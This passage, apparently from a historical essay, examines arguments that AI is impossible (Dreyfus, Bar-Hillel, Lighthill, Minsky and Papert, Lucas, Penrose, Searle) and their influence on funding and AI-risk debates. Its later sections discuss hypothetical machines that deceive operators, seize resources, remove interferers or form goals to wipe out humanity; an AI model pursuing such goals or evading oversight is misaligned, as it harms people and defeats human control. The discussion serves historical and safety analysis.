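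Papert argued that Dreyfus faced a dilemma. If Dreyfus said that Mac Hack was not a significant advance, then the "boundary" lay beyond ordinary human competence, and researchers who hoped to reach that level were not deluding themselves. If he admitted he had been wrong about chess, then his method for finding the boundary had failed in the case he discussed most, and there was little reason to trust it elsewhere.

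### From digital computers to written rules

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail.

Dreyfus expanded the RAND paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. In a footnote to the paper, he had mentioned that intelligence might require a body, but had declined to defend the idea. In the book he devoted a chapter to it, along with chapters on human needs and on how people behave in an orderly way without following rules. He also conceded that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent.

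Reviewers complained that the book ignored the most recent five years of research. Their favourite counterexample was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated toy blocks and discussed them in natural English. In a new introduction for the 1979 edition, Dreyfus answered that such successes depended on tiny artificial worlds and did not carry over to the real one. He admitted leaving out some excellent programs, including DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures and competed with human experts, but said they succeeded because their subjects were narrow.

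By then AI researchers had themselves run into what they called the commonsense-knowledge problem. Programs could not follow stories written for children, because they lacked background knowledge that a four-year-old has. Researchers wanted to write that knowledge down. Dreyfus now argued that much of it is know-how that people gain by having bodies and growing up in a culture, and that nobody could turn this know-how into a list of facts and rules.

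Dreyfus still had no argument that a skill could not consist of hidden rules. His brother Stuart supplied one, which they published in *Mind Over Machine* in 1986. Beginners at chess follow rules about material and control of the centre, but a grandmaster sees the right move. It does not follow that the grandmaster is applying those rules unconsciously, any more than an experienced cyclist is using invisible training wheels. AI researchers replied that no one had proposed any other mechanism for producing intelligent behaviour.

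The brothers pointed to neural networks as an alternative. A network learns from examples of inputs and correct outputs, so nobody has to write down a theory of the skill. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that programmers now needed only "an algorithm that enables the computer to acquire skill".

After this, Dreyfus's argument no longer applied to all digital computers. Most of these networks were simulations running on digital computers, which he had said in 1965 could not master Area II. In 1992 he explained that a computer simulating a network did not count as a system that manipulates symbols, so his objections to symbolic AI did not apply to it. He also withdrew his claim to have found a necessary limit. He wrote that the failure of symbolic AI did not mean it was impossible, because "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof".

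### Doubts about neural networks

Dreyfus did not expect networks to succeed either. He thought the approach, after long neglect, was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". His main worry was whether networks could generalise from training examples to new cases. He told a story, without giving a source, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their common sense.

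He also argued that in this kind of training the intelligence comes from the person who chooses the examples. When circumstances change, as they did in the oil crisis of 1973, even the trainer may not know the right answers.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a signal that measures how much they helped or hurt. Gerald Tesauro had recently used it to build a backgammon program that played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. Dreyfus called the method "a small step in the right direction". But he saw no way for such a program to cope with situations unlike those it had met, or to learn which features of a situation mattered. A baseball manager may know a batter's average in day games, against left-handed pitchers and overall, but still has to see which figure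 matters today, and adding more statistics does not help. Dreyfus thought substantial progress towards this kind of AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### What Dreyfus said about danger

In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus did not discuss whether AI could be dangerous. He mentioned Wiener only as someone who had overrated chess programs, and did not address Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue badly chosen goals.

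Papert, not Dreyfus, raised the question of preparation. He wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced", and that it was cowardice to respond by relying on philosophers' assurances that computers could go no further. He meant threats to the social structure and to people's self-image, not catastrophe. He still charged that an argument about the limits of machines was giving people false comfort, though he named no decision that had changed as a result.

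Dreyfus did quote one warning in the introduction to his 1972 book. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had written that machines might soon learn to improve their own ability to solve problems. He thought this could begin "a spiral of acceleration" and that it might be hard to build a reliable "governor" to restrain it. Dreyfus presented this, alongside magazine stories about talking robots, as an example of the claims about AI that needed examining. He did not ask whether such a governor would be needed if Minsky was right. In 1979 he summed up the mood his book had opposed as one of "impressive print-outs and dire predictions of superintelligent robots", treating the warnings as part of the hype.

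Yet some of Dreyfus's objections describe problems that would make a capable machine dangerous. In 1965 he argued that people often cannot state their goals in advance, because they discover them while solving the problem. In 1992 he made a similar point about reinforcement learning. The rules of a game determine the program's reward, but for most of human life nobody can write a rule for how good each action is. Dreyfus took this as a reason to doubt that such machines would ever act as people do. Wiener had started from much the same difficulty and asked what would happen if someone wrote the wrong rule and the machine was good at following it.

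## Machine translation, Lighthill and the funding cuts of 1966 to 1974

Between 1966 and 1974, American and British funders cut funding for several kinds of AI research. Popular histories call the result the first *AI winter*, a period of reduced funding and interest. If an impossibility argument caused any of these cuts, it was most likely Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument about machine translation. Bar-Hillel was a leading figure in that field and made his case directly to a funder. Within a few years, the US government had largely stopped funding machine translation research.

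### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, surveyed the field for the US Office of Naval Research. In his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he called it unreasonable to aim at fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation without human help that is as good as a qualified translator's. He gave his reason in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

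Bar-Hillel was attacking the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 proposal that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. He replied that this works only for intelligent readers. His counterexample was "the box was in the pen", the sentence that Dreyfus later borrowed. Readers take "pen" to mean "playpen" because they know the sizes of the objects, which the surrounding words do not supply. A program with a rule that "pen" near "inkstand" means a writing tool would translate "the pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "the inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.

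Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called the encyclopedia this would require "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to make it do so in the circumstances where an intelligent person would.

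That is a reason to expect slow progress, but it is not a proof. Bar-Hillel varied the strength of his claim. In 1960 he wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could find the right meaning of "pen", but also, more cautiously, that fully automatic translation would not come "in the foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1962) was firmer, and thought it quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people, even for scientific texts.

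Bar-Hillel also warned against overestimating partial success. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. Most of the work seems finished, but he thought that the remainder would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few per cent would always be out of reach.

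Bar-Hillel did not want funders to abandon translation by computer. He complained that researchers had misled their sponsors into waiting for a perfect system when they could already have been building centres where computers did part of the work and people corrected the output. One section of his full survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), is about how soon this partly mechanised translation could be on sale.

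### What the ALPAC committee found

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had paid for machine translation for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In 1964 the Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect". It printed samples from four systems, one of which translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed editors in 1962, and the edited translation took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. In a test with physics texts,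 readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee's other main reason was economic rather than technical. It found no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. That service charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force was spending $36 per thousand Russian words on edited machine translation. Even a much better program would have been hard to justify on cost.

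ALPAC wrote that a sudden success in machine translation was very unlikely but could not be ruled out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, although he thought the machine would first have to understand what it was translating. The committee recommended funding the scientific study of language with computers, as well as practical improvements to translation, including machine aids for human translators. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the study of language.

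The main report does not name Bar-Hillel or list him among the people who appeared before the committee. His argument may have reached the committee through one of its members, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. Oettinger (1963) had called Bar-Hillel's critique too well known to repeat and agreed with its "main outlines". But if the committee had wanted to rest its case on this argument, it could easily have cited it. It relied instead on tests, prices and the supply of translators.

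### Spending before and after the report

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer for research in the United States, because the larger figure includes foreign grants, loosely related linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

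Sponsors had cut some of their funding before the committee met. According to ALPAC's figures, the Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959 and $561,000 in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, the year its own translation facility became fully operational, and then fell to $680,000. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their funds for four or five years.

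These dates could equally reflect the influence of Bar-Hillel's argument, published in 1959 and 1960, or disappointment with the Georgetown system. The Navy's record counts against Bar-Hillel's influence. Its research office had commissioned his survey, yet the Navy increased its spending on machine translation from $50,000 in 1961 to $150,000 in 1964.

After the ALPAC report, large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years, according to Hutchins. A few projects survived, including one at Wayne State University until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Others, at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan, had ended before the report. ALPAC probably turned a decline into a near-complete stop, but the committee's reasons were poor results and lack of need.

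The Georgetown researchers thought the committee had been unfair. Their director, R. Ross Macdonald, told Nelson that the committee had not consulted them or properly studied the places already using machine translation. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited output and were satisfied with it because it arrived quickly. Macdonald also predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four or five years, the kind of promise that had made sponsors wary.

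Many people took the report to mean more than it did. Hutchins writes that the public and other scientists heard that machine translation was hopeless, and that for years an interest in it was "almost shameful". A letter printed at the front of the report explains that some members of the Academy had asked Pierce for his statement on linguistics because they feared that the report, read alone, might end support for that field too.

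### Lighthill's survey of AI

In Britain the link between critic and funder was much more direct. McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI so that the council could decide on funding requests. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) that he had agreed to describe how AI appeared to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion.

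Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or guide missiles. Category C was using computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the bridge between them, which in practice meant building robots and general problem-solving programs. He thought A and C were respectable but had progressed less than people had hoped, and that B had failed. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

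His technical argument against category B was based on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Suppose a robot can take any of 10 actions at each step, and its computer checks a million sequences of actions per second. A five-step task has 10⁵ sequences, which take a tenth of a second to check. A ten-step task has 10¹⁰ and takes nearly three hours. A fifteen-step task has 10¹⁵ and takes about 32 years. With a computer a thousand times faster, the robot could plan only three more steps in the same time.

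The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a program that checks every sequence. If the robot's program can rule out all but two actions at each step, the fifteen-step task has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sequences, and the original computer finishes in a thirtieth of a second. Lighthill knew this, but he complained that the knowledge needed for such shortcuts came from people and applied to one problem at a time, so nobody had a general method. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint about the researchers who sorted the rules of logic for their program in advance. The combinatorial explosion left open whether a machine could acquire that knowledge for itself.

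AI researchers answered in print and on television. The council published the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with a response by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments by three others, including Donald Michie, who led robotics work at Edinburgh. In a debate the BBC broadcast that year, Lighthill faced Michie, the American AI researcher John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, and argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill's categories left out the chief aim of AI researchers, which was to study problem solving itself, apart from both applications and brains.

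Historians usually credit the survey with ending support for AI at most British universities, and Michie's robotics group suffered badly. The funder had asked for advice to help it make a decision, and it made cuts after receiving a harsh verdict. This is the best evidence from the period that a sceptic's argument affected funding. But the argument was a forecast based on disappointing results and a real technical obstacle, and it left room for machines that did particular jobs well. The cuts also did not last. In the 1980s Britain started the Alvey programme in advanced computing, which cost about $500 million according to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018).

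### Perceptrons

One argument from these years was a mathematical proof. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied simple neural networks of the kind Rosenblatt had made famous. A textbook example illustrates their limits. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold *t*. The task is to output "yes" only when exactly one input is 1.

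- With both inputs 0 it must answer "no", so *t* cannot be below 0.
- With one input on it must answer "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be above *t*.
- With both on it must answer "no", so *a* + *b* cannot be above *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each above *t*, their sum is above 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. No choice of weights meets all the conditions.

Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Minsky and Papert knew that their theorems did not cover networks with more layers, though they guessed that extending the approach would prove "sterile". Many readers took the guess as part of the proof and concluded that neural networks in general had no future. The book probably put off researchers and funders, but it cannot explain the whole decline, because work on neural networks had already slowed considerably by the mid-1960s. Minsky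 and Papert were also leading advocates of symbolic AI, so this impossibility argument helped one kind of AI compete with another.

### The American defence cuts

Most American money for AI came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which began funding the field on a large scale in 1962. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes several pressures on this funding from 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new director of ARPA's computing office, gave AI its own budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military support for basic research to work with a "direct and apparent" military use. Researchers had to produce interim reports and tangible results.

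Lighthill's survey may have added to the pressure. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI work, and money then moved away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that the survey "didn't affect this country".

Accounts of how much money AI lost also differ. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered ARPA cutting contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing" because researchers had kept promising more than they could deliver. The National Research Council found that AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". Both accounts can be right if ARPA cancelled some contracts and kept paying for others.

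The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. According to his lecture slides, membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership does not measure funding, but the field was not collapsing if its membership nearly tripled in five years. Haigh told the technology podcast network TWiT that the sense of a freeze came mainly from a few elite laboratories that had lost easy government money. In a follow-up in Communications of the ACM, he dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s boom.

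The plainest claim of impossibility in this history did not prevent funding. When Roberts planned a programme on speech understanding, a committee led by Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, advised against it. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that making a computer understand human speech would be impossible. Roberts went ahead in 1971 and committed $3 million a year for five years. DARPA ended the programme after a dispute over whether its systems had met their targets, and resumed large-scale speech research in 1984.

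### Did any funder cite Dreyfus?

There is no sign that Dreyfus's arguments led any official to cut funding. ALPAC could not have relied on his published paper, because Pierce signed the letter submitting its report in August 1965, four months before RAND released *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The influence ran from machine translation researchers to Dreyfus, who had used Bar-Hillel and Oettinger as evidence. The National Research Council's history of federal money for AI does not mention him. An official may have read Dreyfus without saying so, but other, well-documented causes explain the cuts.

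Dreyfus's criticism seems to have helped redirect AI research rather than end it. Haigh attributes the field's turn in the 1970s towards representing knowledge partly to criticism from Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT.

Paul Armer, the RAND manager who hired Dreyfus, had already complained in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a paper from the early 1960s, that negative attitudes were inhibiting research. He may have been right about industry. An internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council, which does not give IBM's reasons. But ARPA's money began to arrive in 1962, and MIT was soon spending about a third of a $2.3 million annual computing budget on AI. Negative attitudes may have done some harm, but they did not prevent the largest expansion the field had yet seen.

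### What the cuts meant for safety

The funding cuts delayed dangerous AI only slightly, if at all. They ended some work on translation and robots, but neither was close to producing the machines that Wiener and Good had warned about. The field kept growing, and in 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion computing programme with AI as one of its main goals. There is no evidence that anyone used any delay to study how to control capable machines.

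AI's loss of credibility could also have made warnings about it look foolish. Some evidence supports this, though it concerns fears about jobs. According to Garvey, more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 dealt with the effects of automation and related technology, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Garvey writes that these fears faded in the late 1960s, as it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises. US unemployment was also below 4% from 1966 to 1969, which would have calmed people anyway. If Garvey is right, the failed promises were enough to ease the fears, without philosophical arguments about what machines cannot do.

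The same failures would have weakened warnings about machines escaping control, since Minsky and others had made both the promises and the warnings. In 1970 it was reasonable to worry less about the next ten years, but it would have been a mistake to stop worrying altogether. The reputation of machine translation suggests how easily people make that kind of mistake. Thirty years after a report had called success merely unlikely, Hutchins found many people still repeating the "failure" of machine translation as an indisputable fact. But nobody has produced a case from these years in which a funder or official rejected a warning about dangerous machines because AI had disappointed.

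There is better evidence for a modest benefit, which is that testing improved. ALPAC found that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and one of the committee's members, the psychologist John Carroll, designed an experiment to measure it. Hutchins says the experiment greatly influenced later evaluations. After the quarrel over its first speech programme, DARPA agreed tests with researchers in advance and held them every year. These tests measured usefulness, not danger, but judging whether a machine is safe also requires checking what it does.

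Bar-Hillel had also pointed out a danger in programs that usually work. In a chemistry paper, a given Russian word almost always has the same English meaning, so a program with a chemistry glossary will almost always translate it correctly. When the word means something else, the program will produce a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and the human editor will have no reason to correct it.

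## Arguments that set no limit on behaviour: Lucas, Searle and Penrose

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus argued that programs would fail at particular tasks, so a good enough program could prove them wrong. In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made an argument that no program could refute by performing well. He argued that even a computer that answered questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would not understand a word of the language or mean anything by its answers.

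The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had taken a position between these two in 1961. He named one thing that each machine could not do, but admitted it was trivial. The physicist Roger Penrose later used the same mathematics to claim a much larger limit.

### The sentence a machine cannot prove

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system has starting assumptions and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its denial.

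For any formal system S that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, now known as the Gödel sentence of S, which amounts to "G cannot be proved in S". The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that S proves G. S can also check that proof, so it proves that G is provable, which contradicts G. S is therefore inconsistent.
2. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G.
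3. But G states exactly that. So if S is consistent, G is true.

Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so someone with enough time and paper could write its workings down as a formal system. The machine can never produce that system's Gödel sentence as a truth, but a person who follows the three steps can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the person's mind is not that machine, or any other machine that anyone proposes.

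Adding G to the machine's assumptions does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences endlessly has another that it cannot prove.

In 1950 Turing had replied to an argument of this kind that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time, not over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was trying to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better. He accepted that a machine might do better than people in nearly all other respects. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still worry that machines could be dangerous.

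### Do people know that they are consistent?

The main objection to step 3 is that the reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can generally prove that much itself. To assert G outright, a person also has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if a person's reasoning is a formal system, the person is in the same position as the machine. People can sometimes argue from outside a simple system that it is consistent, but it is not clear how they could do this for their own reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

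Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and drop a contradiction when they notice it. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, yet people do not believe every statement. He later added that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

These replies do not answer the objection. Having to assume something does not make it true, and people may hold contradictory beliefs without ever noticing. Even careful mathematicians miss errors. *Philosophical Foundations* gives the example of Alfred Kempe, whose colleagues widely accepted his 1879 proof of the four-colour map theorem until Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw in 1890.

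Another critic, Paul Benacerraf, argued that the mind might be a formal system too complicated for anyone to write out, in which case people could not find their own Gödel sentence. Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help with the search. C. H. Whiteley, in a reply also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied its method to Lucas himself, using a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true and everybody except Lucas can say so, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has an inferior kind of mind.

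### Penrose's larger claim

Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded from it that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that scientists might need a revolution in physics to explain it. In the 1994 book, he argued that no computation could even properly simulate the brain activity that produces awareness.

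Penrose was therefore making a capability claim. If he was right, people have a kind of understanding whose results no computer program can fully reproduce. But his case relies on Gödel's theorem in much the same way as Lucas's, so he too has to explain how people know that their reasoning is sound.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out little that matters for safety. A computer could plan an attack or deceive its operators without proving its own Gödel sentence. Penrose would need a separate argument that those tasks require the understanding he thought computers lack.

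### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to researchers who said that their programs literally understood language. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though this is not stated in the story, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

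Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some Chinese symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story and the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it does not understand Chinese either.

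Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols without reference to what the symbols mean (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.

Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

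The room is meant to establish the third premise. Searle was attacking the view he called *strong AI*, that the right program is all a mind requires. His conclusion is narrower than "machines cannot think", since he regarded the brain as a thinking machine and left open whether people could build another out of different materials.

Searle's argument also sets no limit on behaviour, because he assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He wrote chess instructions that a person could follow to beat an opponent without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols had anything to do with chess.

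### Replies to the room

Searle's 1980 paper answered several replies that he had met when he presented the argument at universities.

According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes the man, the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

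The philosopher David Cole and others think this answer fails. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it. This argument does not prove that the program creates understanding.

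According to the **robot reply**, a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be connected to real things. Searle pointed out that anyone who says this has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and sees only symbols. Defenders of the systems reply can again ask why his ignorance should mean that the robot doesn't understand.

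**The brain simulator reply.** A program could simulate every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge network of water pipes, connected in the same way as the neurons. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought such a simulation would copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He did not know which features of the brain supply that power and considered this a question for scientists.

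In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks. He replaced the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one part of a network. He reasoned that one man working step by step could carry out any computation the network performs without coming to understand Chinese. Dreyfus had exempted neural networks from his objections to symbolic AI, but Searle's argument applies to every program, including today's language models. In November 2025, two months after Searle's death, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* still used the Chinese Room to distinguish what AI does from human thought.

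The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warned against trusting intuitions about such cases. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light is not electromagnetic. Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic radiation has physical powers, whereas the only power of symbols is to cause the next step in the program. Even if that power is too little for understanding, a program can cause harm when its next step moves a robot's arm or sends a payment.

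### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

People can easily move from "it has no real intentions" to "it cannot threaten us". An essay on Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books encouraged this by complaining that people who accept strong AI seem compelled to agree that computers will overtake all human abilities and that robots will supersede humanity. A reader might infer that rejecting strong AI also rules out robots superseding humanity.

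Searle himself drew a similar inference in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. In that book, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity.

Searle distinguished things that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He put machine computation in the second group. In his view, a person adding 2 and 2 really is computing, but a pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states that people interpret as addition. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes him as writing that there is "no psychological reality at all" in the calculator. This goes further than his Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which he accepted that a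 machine runs a program and denied only that this was enough for understanding.

He then applied the point to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Searle's view, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess, and Deep Blue did not literally play because it was conscious of nothing. He thought a superintelligent computer would likewise have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

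Searle anticipated an objection, asking "Why isn't appropriate behavior enough?" He agreed that it was enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. But he argued that the fear of a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" depends on the malice being real, which requires consciousness. He concluded that superintelligent computers killing everyone "all by themselves" was "not a real danger".

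Searle accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. He also thought someone might one day build an artificial brain that produced consciousness. It would have to duplicate what a real brain does rather than simulate it, just as an artificial heart pumps blood.

### Why goal-directed behaviour is enough

Searle's argument works against the fear that computers will come to hate people, but Bostrom's warning did not depend on hatred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that shared Bostrom's concerns, pointed this out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Bostrom had defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and in a footnote that named Searle, he wrote that the question of "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his book. He worried that a machine whose only goal was to calculate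 the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might interfere, because both would help it calculate.

Searle considered programmers who intend a massacre and machines that intend one. He left out the case Wiener had described in 1960, in which a programmer who means no harm gives a machine a goal that it pursues in a harmful way. MIRI offered a real example of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. But the software was not pursuing a goal by clever means, so the example supports only part of Bostrom's warning.

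In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepted the Chinese Room for the sake of argument and introduced the term "z-desire", with "z" for zombie. A z-desire is a state that affects behaviour as a desire would, but in a machine that feels nothing. Chess programs learn how to value positions much as Samuel's checkers program did. One might come to value having both rooks on a certain file, and keep moving them there, although no programmer told it to. Knowing that this is only a z-desire doesn't help its opponent. Häggström argued that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips could form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

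Searle ruled out that outcome on principle, but chess programs are a counterexample, because they are not conscious and already form goals that nobody gave them. The example does not show that the outcome is likely, since that depends on what such a machine could do and how its makers had trained it.

Searle also compared simulated thought to a simulated storm, which leaves no one wet. *Philosophical Foundations* replies that a simulation of addition is addition, and a simulation of a chess game is a chess game. Planning is like chess in this respect. If a machine connected to the world carries out the steps of a simulated plan, the results are the same as if it had really planned them.

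Searle also wrote in the review that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought Searle had this backwards. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) observed that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. Searle had named driving as a task for which behaviour is enough, and a self-driving car can run someone over.

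MIRI conceded that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that a machine would need it to plan as well as people do. This point might have saved Searle's conclusion, but he could not easily use it, because he had granted in 1980 that a program with no understanding could match a native speaker's answers.

### Readers who were reassured, and readers who were not

Some readers repeated Searle's inference. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarised him as saying that computers have no will and "thus pose no danger to us" unless people misuse them. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022), a member of an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, asked whether many effective altruists were wasting their time if Searle was right. One reply quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had set Searle's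 objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He did so because machines that behave superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Searle told the newspaper Ny Tid that he sometimes lectured to Google employees and told them they were "talking nonsense" about machines becoming conscious. He did not mention anyone changing their plans as a result, and no funder or official seems to have cited his argument as a reason for turning down safety work.

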